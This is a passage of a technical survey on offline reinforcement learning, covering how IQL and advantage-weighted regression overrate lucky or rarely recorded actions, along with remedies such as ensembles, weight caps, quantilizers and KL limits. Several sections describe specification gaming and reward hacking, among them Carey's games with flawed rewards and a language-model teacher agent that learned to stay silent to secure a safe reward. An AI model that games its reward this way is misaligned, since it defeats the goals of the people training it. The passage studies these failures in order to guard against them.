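Suppose the bug-repair agent can read the documentation, which leads to a state worth 0.60, or start a debugger, which leads to a state worth 0.50. The log contains both choices equally often. In each later state, all recorded actions are equally good. After reading the documentation, the agent has few options, and the log contains about 600 tries of each, so the estimates of their values have a standard error of 0.02. The debugger has so many commands that the log contains only about six tries of each, so the standard error is 0.20.

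| τ | Value after documentation | Value after debugger | Policy's probability of the debugger, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 63% |

At τ = 0.9, the critic assigns a higher value to the worse option because it has less information about that option, even though every action in the example is in the log.

### Luck in returns and transitions

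Further training can average out errors from imperfect fitting, but not errors from luck in the logged outcomes, because every pass through the data reuses the same outcomes.

Weights based on raw returns are larger for actions that had lucky outcomes, as the example of the two slot-machine arms showed. Copying only the trajectories with the highest returns has the same weakness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling problem with three actions in which methods that imitate high-return behaviour fail even with infinite data.

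This weakness is hard to see on standard benchmarks. A baseline from Kostrikov and colleagues that clones the top 10% of trajectories scored 666.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, far above plain imitation and close to IQL. The simulated physics in these tasks is deterministic, so a high return mostly reflects good actions. The baseline scored only 134.2 on AntMaze, little more than a third of IQL's score, but this is probably because it can't stitch together parts of different trajectories.

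#### Methods without a Q-function

IQL is meant to avoid rewarding luck by averaging over outcomes in Q before it takes the expectile over actions in V. Some popular variants leave out Q, fit V(s) directly to the upper expectile of r + γV(s′), and weight each recorded action by the one-step advantage V(s′) − V(s). Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, use this approach to train policies to reach a given goal. They say that the one-step advantage is biased in stochastic environments because using it assumes that the action caused the transition. They also describe the values as optimistic.

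An example shows how large both effects can be. An agent can restart an unreliable server, which leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Or it can read the server's logs, which always leads to a state worth 0.6. The data contain both actions equally often.

| Method | V(s) at τ = 0.9 | Policy's probability of restarting, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with exact Q-values | 0.59 | 27% |
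| Without Q, one-step advantage | 0.85 | 96% |

No action in this state is worth more than 0.6, but the method without a Q-function assigns the state a value of 0.85. *HIQL* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of this kind, explains that such training implicitly treats all noise as controllable. It is impossible to tell from states alone whether a good outcome came from a good action or from chance.

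Zhou and colleagues report that the approach works well in practice. Their 16 benchmark datasets cover mazes, block stacking and puzzles, but not the benchmark's teleport mazes, which add random transitions. *OGBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, compares ordinary large mazes with teleport mazes of the same size. Methods without a separate Q-function lost relatively more performance in the teleport mazes. One method still performed well there, probably because of its Monte Carlo critic. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a smaller performance loss relative to IQL when only the upper level of a two-level method ignored actions.

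Developers accept this bias because a critic that ignores actions can learn from data without action labels. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) uses the one-step advantage in a baseline for data with action labels on only 5% of the steps. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, learns from robot runs, human interventions and videos of people. Its critic takes only states as input because these sources don't share one set of actions, and a Q-function would tend to overfit the action input.

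Luck affects expectiles more when they are taken over longer stretches of a run. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) takes an expectile over multi-step returns and warns that its algorithm would not suit highly stochastic environments. In a deterministic environment, the same expectile favours better sequences of actions.

#### One outcome is nothing to average

IQL's protection depends on having several outcomes for each action. Suppose each restart in the data differs slightly, say in its timing or settings, so that each exact action occurs only once. A Q-network flexible enough to fit every outcome gives successful restarts a value of 1 and failed ones a value of 0. IQL then values the state at 0.85 and restarts 96% of the time, as the method without Q does.

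Stitching makes this worse, because IQL can combine lucky outcomes from different runs just as it combines good decisions. Suppose a repair requires three steps in a row, each of which works half the time whatever the agent does. The true value at the start is 1/8. If the critic has memorised single outcomes, the expectile at each step is τ times the value of success, so V at the start is τ³, which is 0.34 at τ = 0.7 and 0.73 at τ = 0.9.

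This kind of error has a limit, unlike errors about unseen actions. If the networks fit their targets exactly, no value can exceed the best return possible from combining recorded transitions, which is 1 in the bug-repair log. Imperfect fitting can still push values above that limit.

A corrupted transition acts like an extremely lucky one. According to *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), IQL is fairly robust to corrupted states, actions and rewards, but it is vulnerable to corrupted next states, which produce a few extreme targets r + γV(s′).

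The separate V-network that lets IQL average over outcomes also has a drawback. Omura, Ota and colleagues trained an online method with and without it on a simulated hopping task, varying the amount of noise in the actions. The version without V scored higher at every noise level, which they attribute to the approximation error that another network adds. With τ fixed at 0.7, however, the score of the version without V fell more as the noise increased, as one would expect if it was crediting actions for lucky outcomes.

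### Thin coverage and rare actions

In continuous tasks, where most actions appear exactly once, IQL relies on the V-network to pool similar states. V takes only the state as input, so it fits one number to the actions recorded across similar states, while Q also takes the action and can fit each outcome separately. If Q memorises outcomes while V pools them, the expectile selects the lucky ones. If Q instead smooths over 25 similar state-action pairs, the effect of luck falls by a factor of five, but real differences among the pairs disappear too. How much each network smooths depends on its size, the length of training and the scale of the inputs, and nothing in IQL's losses controls it.

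Rare actions have the largest errors because an average over n independent outcomes has a standard error proportional to 1/√n. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with linear regression, where estimates approach the true line as observations accumulate. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that poor coverage makes Q-values hard to estimate and so leads to overestimation. Estimation errors lead to overestimation only when high estimates are favored over low ones. A rare action is as likely to be unlucky as lucky in the data, but a high expectile gives little weight to the unlucky ones.

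In this example, a state has 120 recorded decisions. In 100 of them the agent takes a common action that succeeds half the time. The other 20 are different actions, each recorded once and each with a 30% chance of success. Six of them succeeded. The table compares the value of the state computed from exact Q-values with the value computed by a critic that has memorised the one recorded outcome of each rare action.

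| Estimate of V | Exact Q-values | Memorised outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SARSA) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| XQL, β = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| In-sample softmax, β = 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Best recorded action | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The in-sample softmax of Xiao and colleagues does worst here, although it did best when the good action was rare. It ignores how often μ took each action, so six lucky accidents far outweigh 100 ordinary decisions. Its value exceeds the largest possible return, partly because it includes a bonus for spreading probability across actions. IQL takes action frequency into account, which limits the damage from rare lucky actions, although Xiao and colleagues object to this dependence.

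The errors harm the policy more than the value estimate. With the memorised Q-values and β = 0.1, the exponential weights put 90% of the probability on the six lucky actions, and the success rate falls from 47% under μ to 32%. This meets the strict criterion for harmful exploitation, even though neither the critic nor the policy has used an action outside the log.

### What experiments show about high expectiles

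Omura, Ota and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They trained soft actor-critic on ten simulated locomotion tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, using the expectile loss instead of the squared error in its critic. They compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy obtained, and found that the estimates exceeded the returns by more as τ rose.

| τ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
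|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 657.9 | 713.6 | 730.7 | 683.4 | 588.2 | 364.9 |

Some optimism helped, but more of it did great harm. Part of the measured bias is intended, however, because at a high τ the critic is supposed to estimate the value of actions that are better than the policy's average. Even an exact critic's estimates would therefore exceed the policy's returns. The experiments were also online, so the policy could try overrated actions and the critic could correct its estimates of them, which IQL can't do with a fixed log. But the critic also evaluated the current policy's actions, which IQL never does.

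Studies of IQL itself mostly report scores. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a high expectile lowered IQL's total score on the D4RL locomotion tasks by 16.2%. This fits the theory, but changing the policy's learning rate lowered the score by 14.4% and removing reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%, so the size of the drop doesn't identify its cause. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the expectile loss to learn representations of states. Performance on 12 D4RL tasks improved as the expectile τ rose to 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.7. The paper suggests overestimation as the cause but doesn't measure it.

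The results are different in mazes. *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports IQL's success rates on AntMaze data whose recorded actions had extra noise or bias that varied with the robot's position.

| Dataset | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, biased | 4.0 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Large maze, noisy | 3.3 | 14.0 | 39.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
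| Medium maze, biased | 21.0 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 0.0 |

Stitching matters so much here that τ = 0.7, the usual setting for locomotion, does badly. The fall from 41.0 to 22.0 on the first row could well come from overestimation, but the medium maze shows no such fall. The zeros at τ = 1 probably have a simpler cause, which is that V starts too high and the loss never lowers it. The experiments subtracted 1 from every reward, so true values are mostly far below zero, while a new network's outputs are typically close to zero. V would therefore stay too high even if the data contained no noise.

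*Reversal Q-Learning* (2026) also found that a high expectile τ often improved results on five OGBench tasks, probably because the data are far from optimal for those tasks. When recorded actions differ greatly in quality, stitching with a high τ brings more benefit, and noise is less likely to change which action looks best. A τ that works in a maze can therefore be too high for locomotion data, where many recorded actions are about equally good.

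The overestimates that Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured during repeated policy improvement were on recorded state-action pairs, so an action's presence in the data doesn't guarantee a sound estimate. Their critic's targets used the current policy's actions, though, so unseen actions may have caused the errors. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares IQL's Q-values on three Walker2d datasets with those of a critic trained online. IQL's values correlated less well with the online critic's than the values from the paper's own method did. However, the comparison rescaled all values to lie between 0 and 1, which would hide a uniform overestimate, and the online critic evaluated a different policy from IQL's.

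None of these experiments compares IQL's estimates for recorded actions with true returns at several values of τ. Restarting a simulator from recorded state-action pairs, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues did, could provide most of this comparison. The returns would have to come from the policy whose value IQL's critic is meant to estimate at each τ, because otherwise the optimism that τ is meant to introduce would again count as error.

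### Double critics, ensembles and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to lower τ, but this weakens stitching. Omura, Ota and colleagues instead lowered τ gradually from 0.9 to 0.5 during training, which raised the average score to 746.1, slightly above the best fixed setting. This schedule suits online learning, where the critic ends up evaluating an improved policy. In IQL, ending at τ = 0.5 would leave the critic evaluating the behaviour policy μ, which would undo the stitching.

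#### The lower of two estimates

IQL already includes one remedy, which is to take the lower of two Q-functions' estimates. Recent descriptions of IQL still include this step, such as those in *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). We can calculate how much it helps if we assume, as before, that many actions are equally good and the errors are normally distributed.

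| Estimate used for V | Inflation at τ = 0.7 | Inflation at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | +0.34 | +0.86 |
| Lower of two, independent errors | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| Lower of two, errors with a correlation of 0.9 | +0.15 | +0.67 |

With independent errors, the second critic removes most of the inflation at τ = 0.9 and overcorrects at 0.7. With highly correlated errors, it removes much less. Both critics train on the same log, so the same lucky outcomes affect both. In the example with six lucky actions, two critics that had memorised the log would produce identical values, so taking the lower one would change nothing.

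The method roughly doubles the resources the critic needs. *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2024), which aims at devices with little memory, also criticizes it for leaving very little room to adjust the bias if underestimation starts to hurt. Double Q-learning, an older method that uses one critic to choose an action and another to evaluate it, also tends to underestimate. In bandit experiments with many actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found a negative bias for Double Q-learning and a positive one for most other methods.

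#### Larger ensembles

Using more critics allows finer control of the bias. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of N estimates, and a larger N moves the bias from overestimation towards underestimation. The right N depends on the environment, and each additional critic adds computation and memory. Finding the right N offline is hard because a developer can't run the policy to check whether the estimates are too high or too low.

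A large ensemble doesn't guarantee good results either. *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested EDAC, a method that uses many critics, with 20, 50 and 100 critics and six settings of another parameter. None of the 18 combinations did well in the medium maze. In the large maze, CQL scored 61.7 on the biased data and 50.3 on the noisy data, while IQL's best scores were 41.0 and 39.0. Caution can therefore help on uneven data, although CQL's penalty is designed for unseen actions rather than rare recorded ones.

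*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) combines several critics with a Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors, so a single extreme target affects the critic less. The drawback is that the critic also learns less from a rare but genuine large reward.

#### Lower confidence bounds

A more general approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. Zhang and colleagues compute the penalty from the two critics that most methods already have:

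$$Q_{\mathrm{LB}}=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}-\kappa\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

This needs no additional networks. They set κ to 1 in all experiments, which makes the bound equal to the lower of the two estimates. Unlike IQL, they use the bound to move the policy's proposed actions towards ones with a high bound, so their method still evaluates unseen actions. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) instead mixes a low expectile of the Q-values into the target. The weight on the low expectile sets the amount of caution, and the right weight depends on how severe the overestimation is in each environment.

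The main drawback of pessimism is that it also lowers the values of good actions. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises an earlier approach for making the values of actions in the data too pessimistic. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* points out that a valid lower bound must hold for every state and action with high probability, which makes a tight bound hard to obtain.

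Suppose the log contains only five cases in which the agent opened the source after a failed test, and four of them ended well. The estimate for opening the source is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.18. The estimate for editing at once is 0.5, based on 500 cases, with a standard error of about 0.02. If the cautious critic subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, opening the source gets 0.44 and editing gets 0.46, so the critic rejects what may well be the best action. It would also reject an action that was worth only 0.3 but succeeded four times out of five by luck. Both actions would have the same recorded outcomes, so a penalty based only on those outcomes cannot keep one and reject the other.

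## How the weights amplify critic error and how far they limit it

Even a good critic has some error on recorded actions, and the exponential weight amplifies it. Overrating an action by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05. The harm to the policy depends on which actions the critic overrates and by how much.

### Independent errors waste effort

Suppose a state has a very large number of recorded actions. Their true advantages A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_A^2$, and the critic adds an independent normal error e with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The weight is then exp(A/β) × exp(e/β), so it reweights the advantages and the errors separately. For the advantages, completing the square gives

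$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{A^2}{2\sigma_A^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{A}{\beta}\Big)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(A-\sigma_A^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma_A^2}\Big)$$

After weighting, the advantages are still normal with the same variance, but their mean rises from 0 to $\sigma_A^2/\beta$. By the same steps, the mean error rises to $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. The estimated gain is the sum of these two means, but the true gain is only the first. With both variances at 1 and β = 0.5, the estimated gain is 4 and the true gain is 2.

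An exact critic would also produce a true gain of 2 at this temperature, so on average the errors don't reduce the gain, but they do move the policy further from μ. The KL divergence from μ is the variance of the estimates divided by 2β². It is 4 with the noisy critic and 2 with the exact one. At a divergence of 4, an exact critic could produce a gain of 2.8.

The errors also concentrate training on fewer examples. A common measure of the effective fraction of a weighted dataset is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. Here it equals exp(−Var(Â)/β²), where Â is the estimated advantage. By this measure, a million recorded actions are equivalent to about 18,000 equally weighted ones with the exact critic and about 340 with the noisy one. In a state with only a few recorded actions, the errors don't average out, so a single error can give a bad action the largest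 weight.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for reward models. It assumes that the true utility has no upper limit, that the error is independent of it, and that both are light-tailed, meaning that very large values are at least exponentially rare. The true utility of the best KL-penalised policy then grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Errors of this kind never make lowering the temperature harmful, at least for the ideal policy.

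### Errors that favour bad actions

The true gain can turn negative if the critic tends to overrate bad actions. When A and e are jointly normal but correlated, the same calculation gives a true gain of $(\sigma_A^2+\mathrm{Cov}(A,e))/\beta$. Suppose the true advantages have standard deviation 1, the errors have standard deviation 2, and their correlation is −0.75. The covariance is then −1.5, so at β = 0.5 the true gain is −1. The estimated gain is still 4, so a developer who saw only the critic's estimates could not tell this case from the harmless one.

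In this model, a reversal requires errors that vary more than the true advantages do. Limits on the return make a negative correlation between errors and true advantages likely. If returns and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, the critic can overrate an action worth 0.1 by up to 0.9, but one worth 0.9 by at most 0.1.

Bad actions can also benefit without any correlation, if the critic's estimates of them are noisier. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues derive how noise affects a single AWR update. They treat the error in one action's estimated advantage as normal, with mean m and standard deviation σ across repeated training runs of the critic. If nothing caps the weights, the average weight is the correct weight multiplied by

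$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{m}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)$$

Both the bias and the variance of the update therefore grow exponentially with the critic's error. The table gives the multiplier for errors that average zero.

| Standard deviation of the error | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 90 | 66 million |

With an error of 0.3 and β = 0.1, the average weight is exp(4.5), or about 90, times the correct weight. The median weight is still correct, but a minority of training runs produce enormous weights that raise the average. The standard deviation of the weight is about 8,100 times the correct weight.

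The harm comes from differences in noise between actions. A multiplier shared by every action in a state cancels, so the theorem alone does not show that AWR picks worse actions. The multiplier for zero-mean errors has the same effect as adding a bonus of σ²/(2β) to the action's advantage. At β = 0.1, an action whose estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2, while a well-covered action with a standard deviation of 0.02 gets only 0.002. Averaged over many such actions, the weights favour the thinly covered ones even if they are worse by almost 0.2. Doubling the temperature halves the bonus, which is a better reason for a moderate β than the size of the errors alone.

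Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but its spread varies. Utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 where utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero everywhere else. They use the example to study selection above a threshold, but exponential weights have the same problem. At β = 0.5, the estimated gain is about 8.5 and the true gain about 0.5, because almost all the weight goes to mediocre options with large positive errors.

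### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the critic's errors e are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(e/β) is infinite at every temperature β. In a finite dataset the average is always finite, but the few samples with the largest errors can receive nearly all the weight.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy moves a small amount of probability onto outcomes with huge errors. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Moving 0.1% of the probability onto errors above 1,000 raises the average estimate by about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.013. With normal errors of the same variance, the same rise would require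 a divergence of 1.5. If the errors are independent of true utility, the policy gains no true utility, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Bounded rewards rule them out, so in the bug-repair log a developer could limit all values to between 0 and 1. Limiting values can be harmful in other settings. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where real profits are heavy-tailed and a cap would remove the incentive to avoid very large losses.

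They also tested two reward models for language models and found mostly light tails. They searched directly for strings that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate, but found no efficient ones. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. These tests don't cover bootstrapped critics, whose errors can build up over many steps.

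If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on utility in practice, with the critic or reward model going wrong more often on bad options. If so, correlated errors are a more pressing worry than heavy tails for ordinary datasets.

### What a cap on the weights does

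Practical implementations cap the weights. With the settings used by Peng and colleagues, a temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20, every action with an estimated advantage above 0.15 gets the same weight. Keswani and colleagues note that a cap limits the variance of the update but adds bias, since it erases the differences among the highest-rated actions. Some of that loss is useful, because an action that the critic overrates by 10 has no more influence than one it overrates by 0.5.

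Keswani and colleagues compared capped AWR with their method, FOCAL, which trains the policy using the critic's slope instead of weights. Both versions used the same critics, including one that predicts violations of a safety limit. On two simulated tasks, with three training runs each, the AWR version's safety cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while FOCAL's stayed below it. The experiment is small, and the theorem about exponential growth doesn't apply directly to capped weights.

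The cap also limits how much the policy can change. With a cap $w_{\max}$, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}=\frac{w(s,a)}{Z(s)}\le\frac{w_{\max}}{Z(s)}$$

Suppose the bug-repair agent occasionally runs a command that discards all unsaved work. At every step, the command has a probability of 0.001 in the log, and the critic badly overrates it. With a cap of 100 and Z = 1, its probability can rise to 0.1 per step. The chance of running the command at least once in 50 steps would then rise from about 5% to over 99%.

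The ratio can exceed the cap when Z(s) is below 1, which happens if most recorded actions have negative estimated advantages. IQL makes this more likely because it subtracts an upper expectile instead of the mean. If every other action in the example has an estimated advantage of −0.2 and β is 0.1, Z falls to about 0.24 and the harmful command can reach a probability of 0.43. A developer who wants a fixed limit on the ratio therefore has to control Z as well as the weights, and Nair and colleagues ran into problems when they estimated Z.

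### The same limit in quantilizers

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed for agents with imperfect goals, are also based mainly on limiting how far any action's probability can rise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. A ratio of 100 in AWR thus corresponds to a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%.

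This limit bounds any harm that the critic's estimates leave out. Suppose the harm from each action is never negative and averages k under μ. If no action's probability rises more than R-fold, the average harm under the new policy is at most Rk. The same bound applies when the harm is the critic's overestimation. If the critic overestimates the values of the actions in a state by 0.01 on average under μ, the new policy's true value is at most 0.01R below its estimated value.

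At R = 100 the gap could be as large as 1, the entire range of returns in the bug-repair log, so the guarantee is useless. At R = 5 it could be at most 0.05. A ratio of 5 would still let the policy always open the source after a failed test, because that command makes up 20% of the recorded choices. Ratios near 100 are only necessary for actions that make up around 1% of the recorded choices, and the critic's value estimates are also least reliable for those actions.

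Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. One rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and another rewarded a car for being far to the right, although its intended goal was to reach the finish. The third was a pinball game in which players could score points by trapping the ball between bumpers. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three games by the true measure of performance. Only the strictest quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

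*Embedded Agency* illustrates the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably safe, while hard selection on a flawed measure might pick only bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. This is a difficulty for advantage weighting because the log usually includes the behavior of mediocre agents. If 30% of the apples are rotten, a limit of R = 5 guarantees nothing, since five times 30% is more than 100%.

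Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a different objection, that weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where its goals are fine. The paper does not expect this to be worth the loss of performance. In AWR, a tight limit reduces performance only slightly when good actions are common in the log but greatly when they are rare, as the example of opening the source shows.

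### When the reference policy is itself a model

The ratio limit compares the ideal policy with μ itself, but a trained network or a clone only approximates μ. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to such an imitation may not keep it close to the people being imitated.

Part of the argument rests on a property of KL divergence. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The divergence from the person to the imitator is tiny. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

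Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns probability to every computable explanation of its data, with more going to shorter ones. One explanation is that people act sensibly until some event that hasn't happened yet, and from then on act only to maximise reward. No data from before the event can count against this explanation. If it takes n more bits to describe than the sensible explanation, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻ⁿ as much probability. A policy that behaves this way after the event therefore incurs only about n bits of divergence in total, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

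Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the simulated student's replies sounded positive. They fixed the total KL divergence from the original model over the whole episode at 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student's replies tended to be empty, which earned a safe, neutral reward. The agents used most of the allowed divergence early on to establish the silence, and could then continue it with little further divergence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and picked the original model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

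Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total divergence instead of the average per token, because making the episodes longer without raising the total did not make the silence less frequent. The same advice applies to the harmful command above, since raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.1 takes a divergence of only 0.37 nats per step but about 18 nats over 50 steps.

The argument applies less directly to AWR than to language models that generate their own training examples. AWR's update uses actions from the log, so it does not search for unlogged actions that a cloned policy could still produce. The risk is greater for methods that sample candidate actions from a clone and use the critic to choose among them, and for any trained policy in situations absent from the log.

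The theorem also describes an idealised imitator that nobody could build. The experiment didn't test every step of the theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found among all plausible models of the demonstrator. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. However, the imitator must sometimes ask for help instead of acting, and there is no practical way to compute it yet.

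A reader on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspects that strange behaviour with a low divergence would still look strange in a high-level summary, so a penalty on summaries might catch it, though this is untested. A contributor to the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* thinks a KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. The teacher experiment partly supports this view, because the agent changed its whole strategy while the total divergence stayed modest.

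### Does AWR use the critic too weakly?

A method that limits the effect of critic errors may also limit the benefit of a good critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) investigated this with 15,488 training runs in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained critics without reference to any policy, using IQL, SARSA or a contrastive method, then extracted policies from the same critics in three ways.

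AWR was one of the three methods. Another, DDPG+BC, balances the critic's ratings against imitation, as TD3+BC does, and follows the critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises the rating fastest. The last draws several actions from a clone and takes the one with the highest rating. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal. The table shows some of the results with IQL critics, averaged over different amounts of data.

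| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of several from a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large ant maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera images and varied goals | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Park and colleagues offer three explanations. AWR's actions stay within the range spanned by recorded ones, while DDPG+BC can follow the critic beyond that range. AWR also effectively learns from fewer examples, since an action with a weight of e¹⁰ far outweighs one with a weight of e². On a small maze dataset, they found that AWR overfitted severely at a temperature of 1/3. Finally, every weight is positive, so AWR raises the probability of every recorded action, including bad ones. If states never repeat, a flexible network can then come close to plain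 imitation, as Kozakowski and colleagues showed.

Staying within the recorded range protects the policy from overrated actions outside it, and moving back towards imitation weakens the influence of everything the critic has learned, including its errors. But having few effective examples makes AWR more vulnerable, because a few lucky recorded actions can dominate the update. AWR is hard to exploit partly because it makes poor use of the critic, but at low temperatures it can still be very sensitive to errors on recorded actions. On the exploratory Walker data, lowering the temperature to 0.01 did not make AWR perform well.

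DDPG+BC has the opposite weakness, because it relies on the critic's ratings of unseen actions, which IQL never corrects. Even if the critic is accurate at every recorded action, its slope between and beyond them can be wrong. In the theory from Keswani and colleagues, the variance of FOCAL's update grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's errors. This does not necessarily favour gradients, because the bound uses the errors at generated actions, which could be far larger than the errors at recorded ones.

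Park and colleagues' conclusion that developers should always prefer DDPG+BC to AWR goes further than their evidence. The large gaps between the methods come mostly from exploratory data, where the critic was trained on a wide range of actions and its slope is more trustworthy. Park and colleagues also tuned each extraction method separately for every task and amount of data, which a developer without a simulator couldn't do. On expert data, Choi and colleagues found a setting at which AWR worked and a gradient-based method failed. Neither group measured how much of a policy's loss came from critic errors, so a higher return doesn't show that a method exploited those errors less.

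Following a gradient also requires an action that can change by small amounts, such as the torque of a joint, where a slightly larger value usually has a slightly different effect. The commands in the bug-repair log have no natural order, so a small step from one command has no meaning. A developer could still train on the critic's ratings of commands that the policy samples.

### Newer ways to extract a policy

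FOCAL uses the critic's gradient but limits how far it can move each training target. The target lies at most λL/2 from the recorded action, where λ is the weight on the critic and L is the critic's steepest slope. With λ = 0.1 and L = 4, the target moves by at most 0.2. FOCAL therefore limits a distance, whereas AWR limits a ratio of probabilities. FOCAL's limit applies only to the training targets, and the trained network may produce actions further away.

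When it acts, FOCAL draws 16 candidate actions, discards those that the safety critic rejects, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated return. Choosing the best of N candidates can raise an action's probability at most N-fold, because the action must first appear among the candidates. The candidates come from a learned model, so this limit is relative to the action's probability under that model, not its probability in the log.

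Keswani and colleagues report that both FOCAL and FISOR, an earlier method that combines weighted regression with a more flexible policy, stayed within the average safety limit on all 26 tasks tested. FOCAL earned clearly higher average returns than FISOR on two of the three groups of tasks and about the same on the third. Weighted regression can evidently be safe enough for this benchmark, though perhaps with lower returns. FOCAL's safety critic still classed some unsafe actions as safe.

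Park and colleagues propose a simpler use of the gradient, which leaves training unchanged. After the policy chooses an action, the system shifts it slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This improved on plain IQL in many of their tasks, partly because it also helps in states that the policy did not see in training. But it gives up AWR's protection, since the shifted action may not be in the training data.

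### Making the weighted fit more robust

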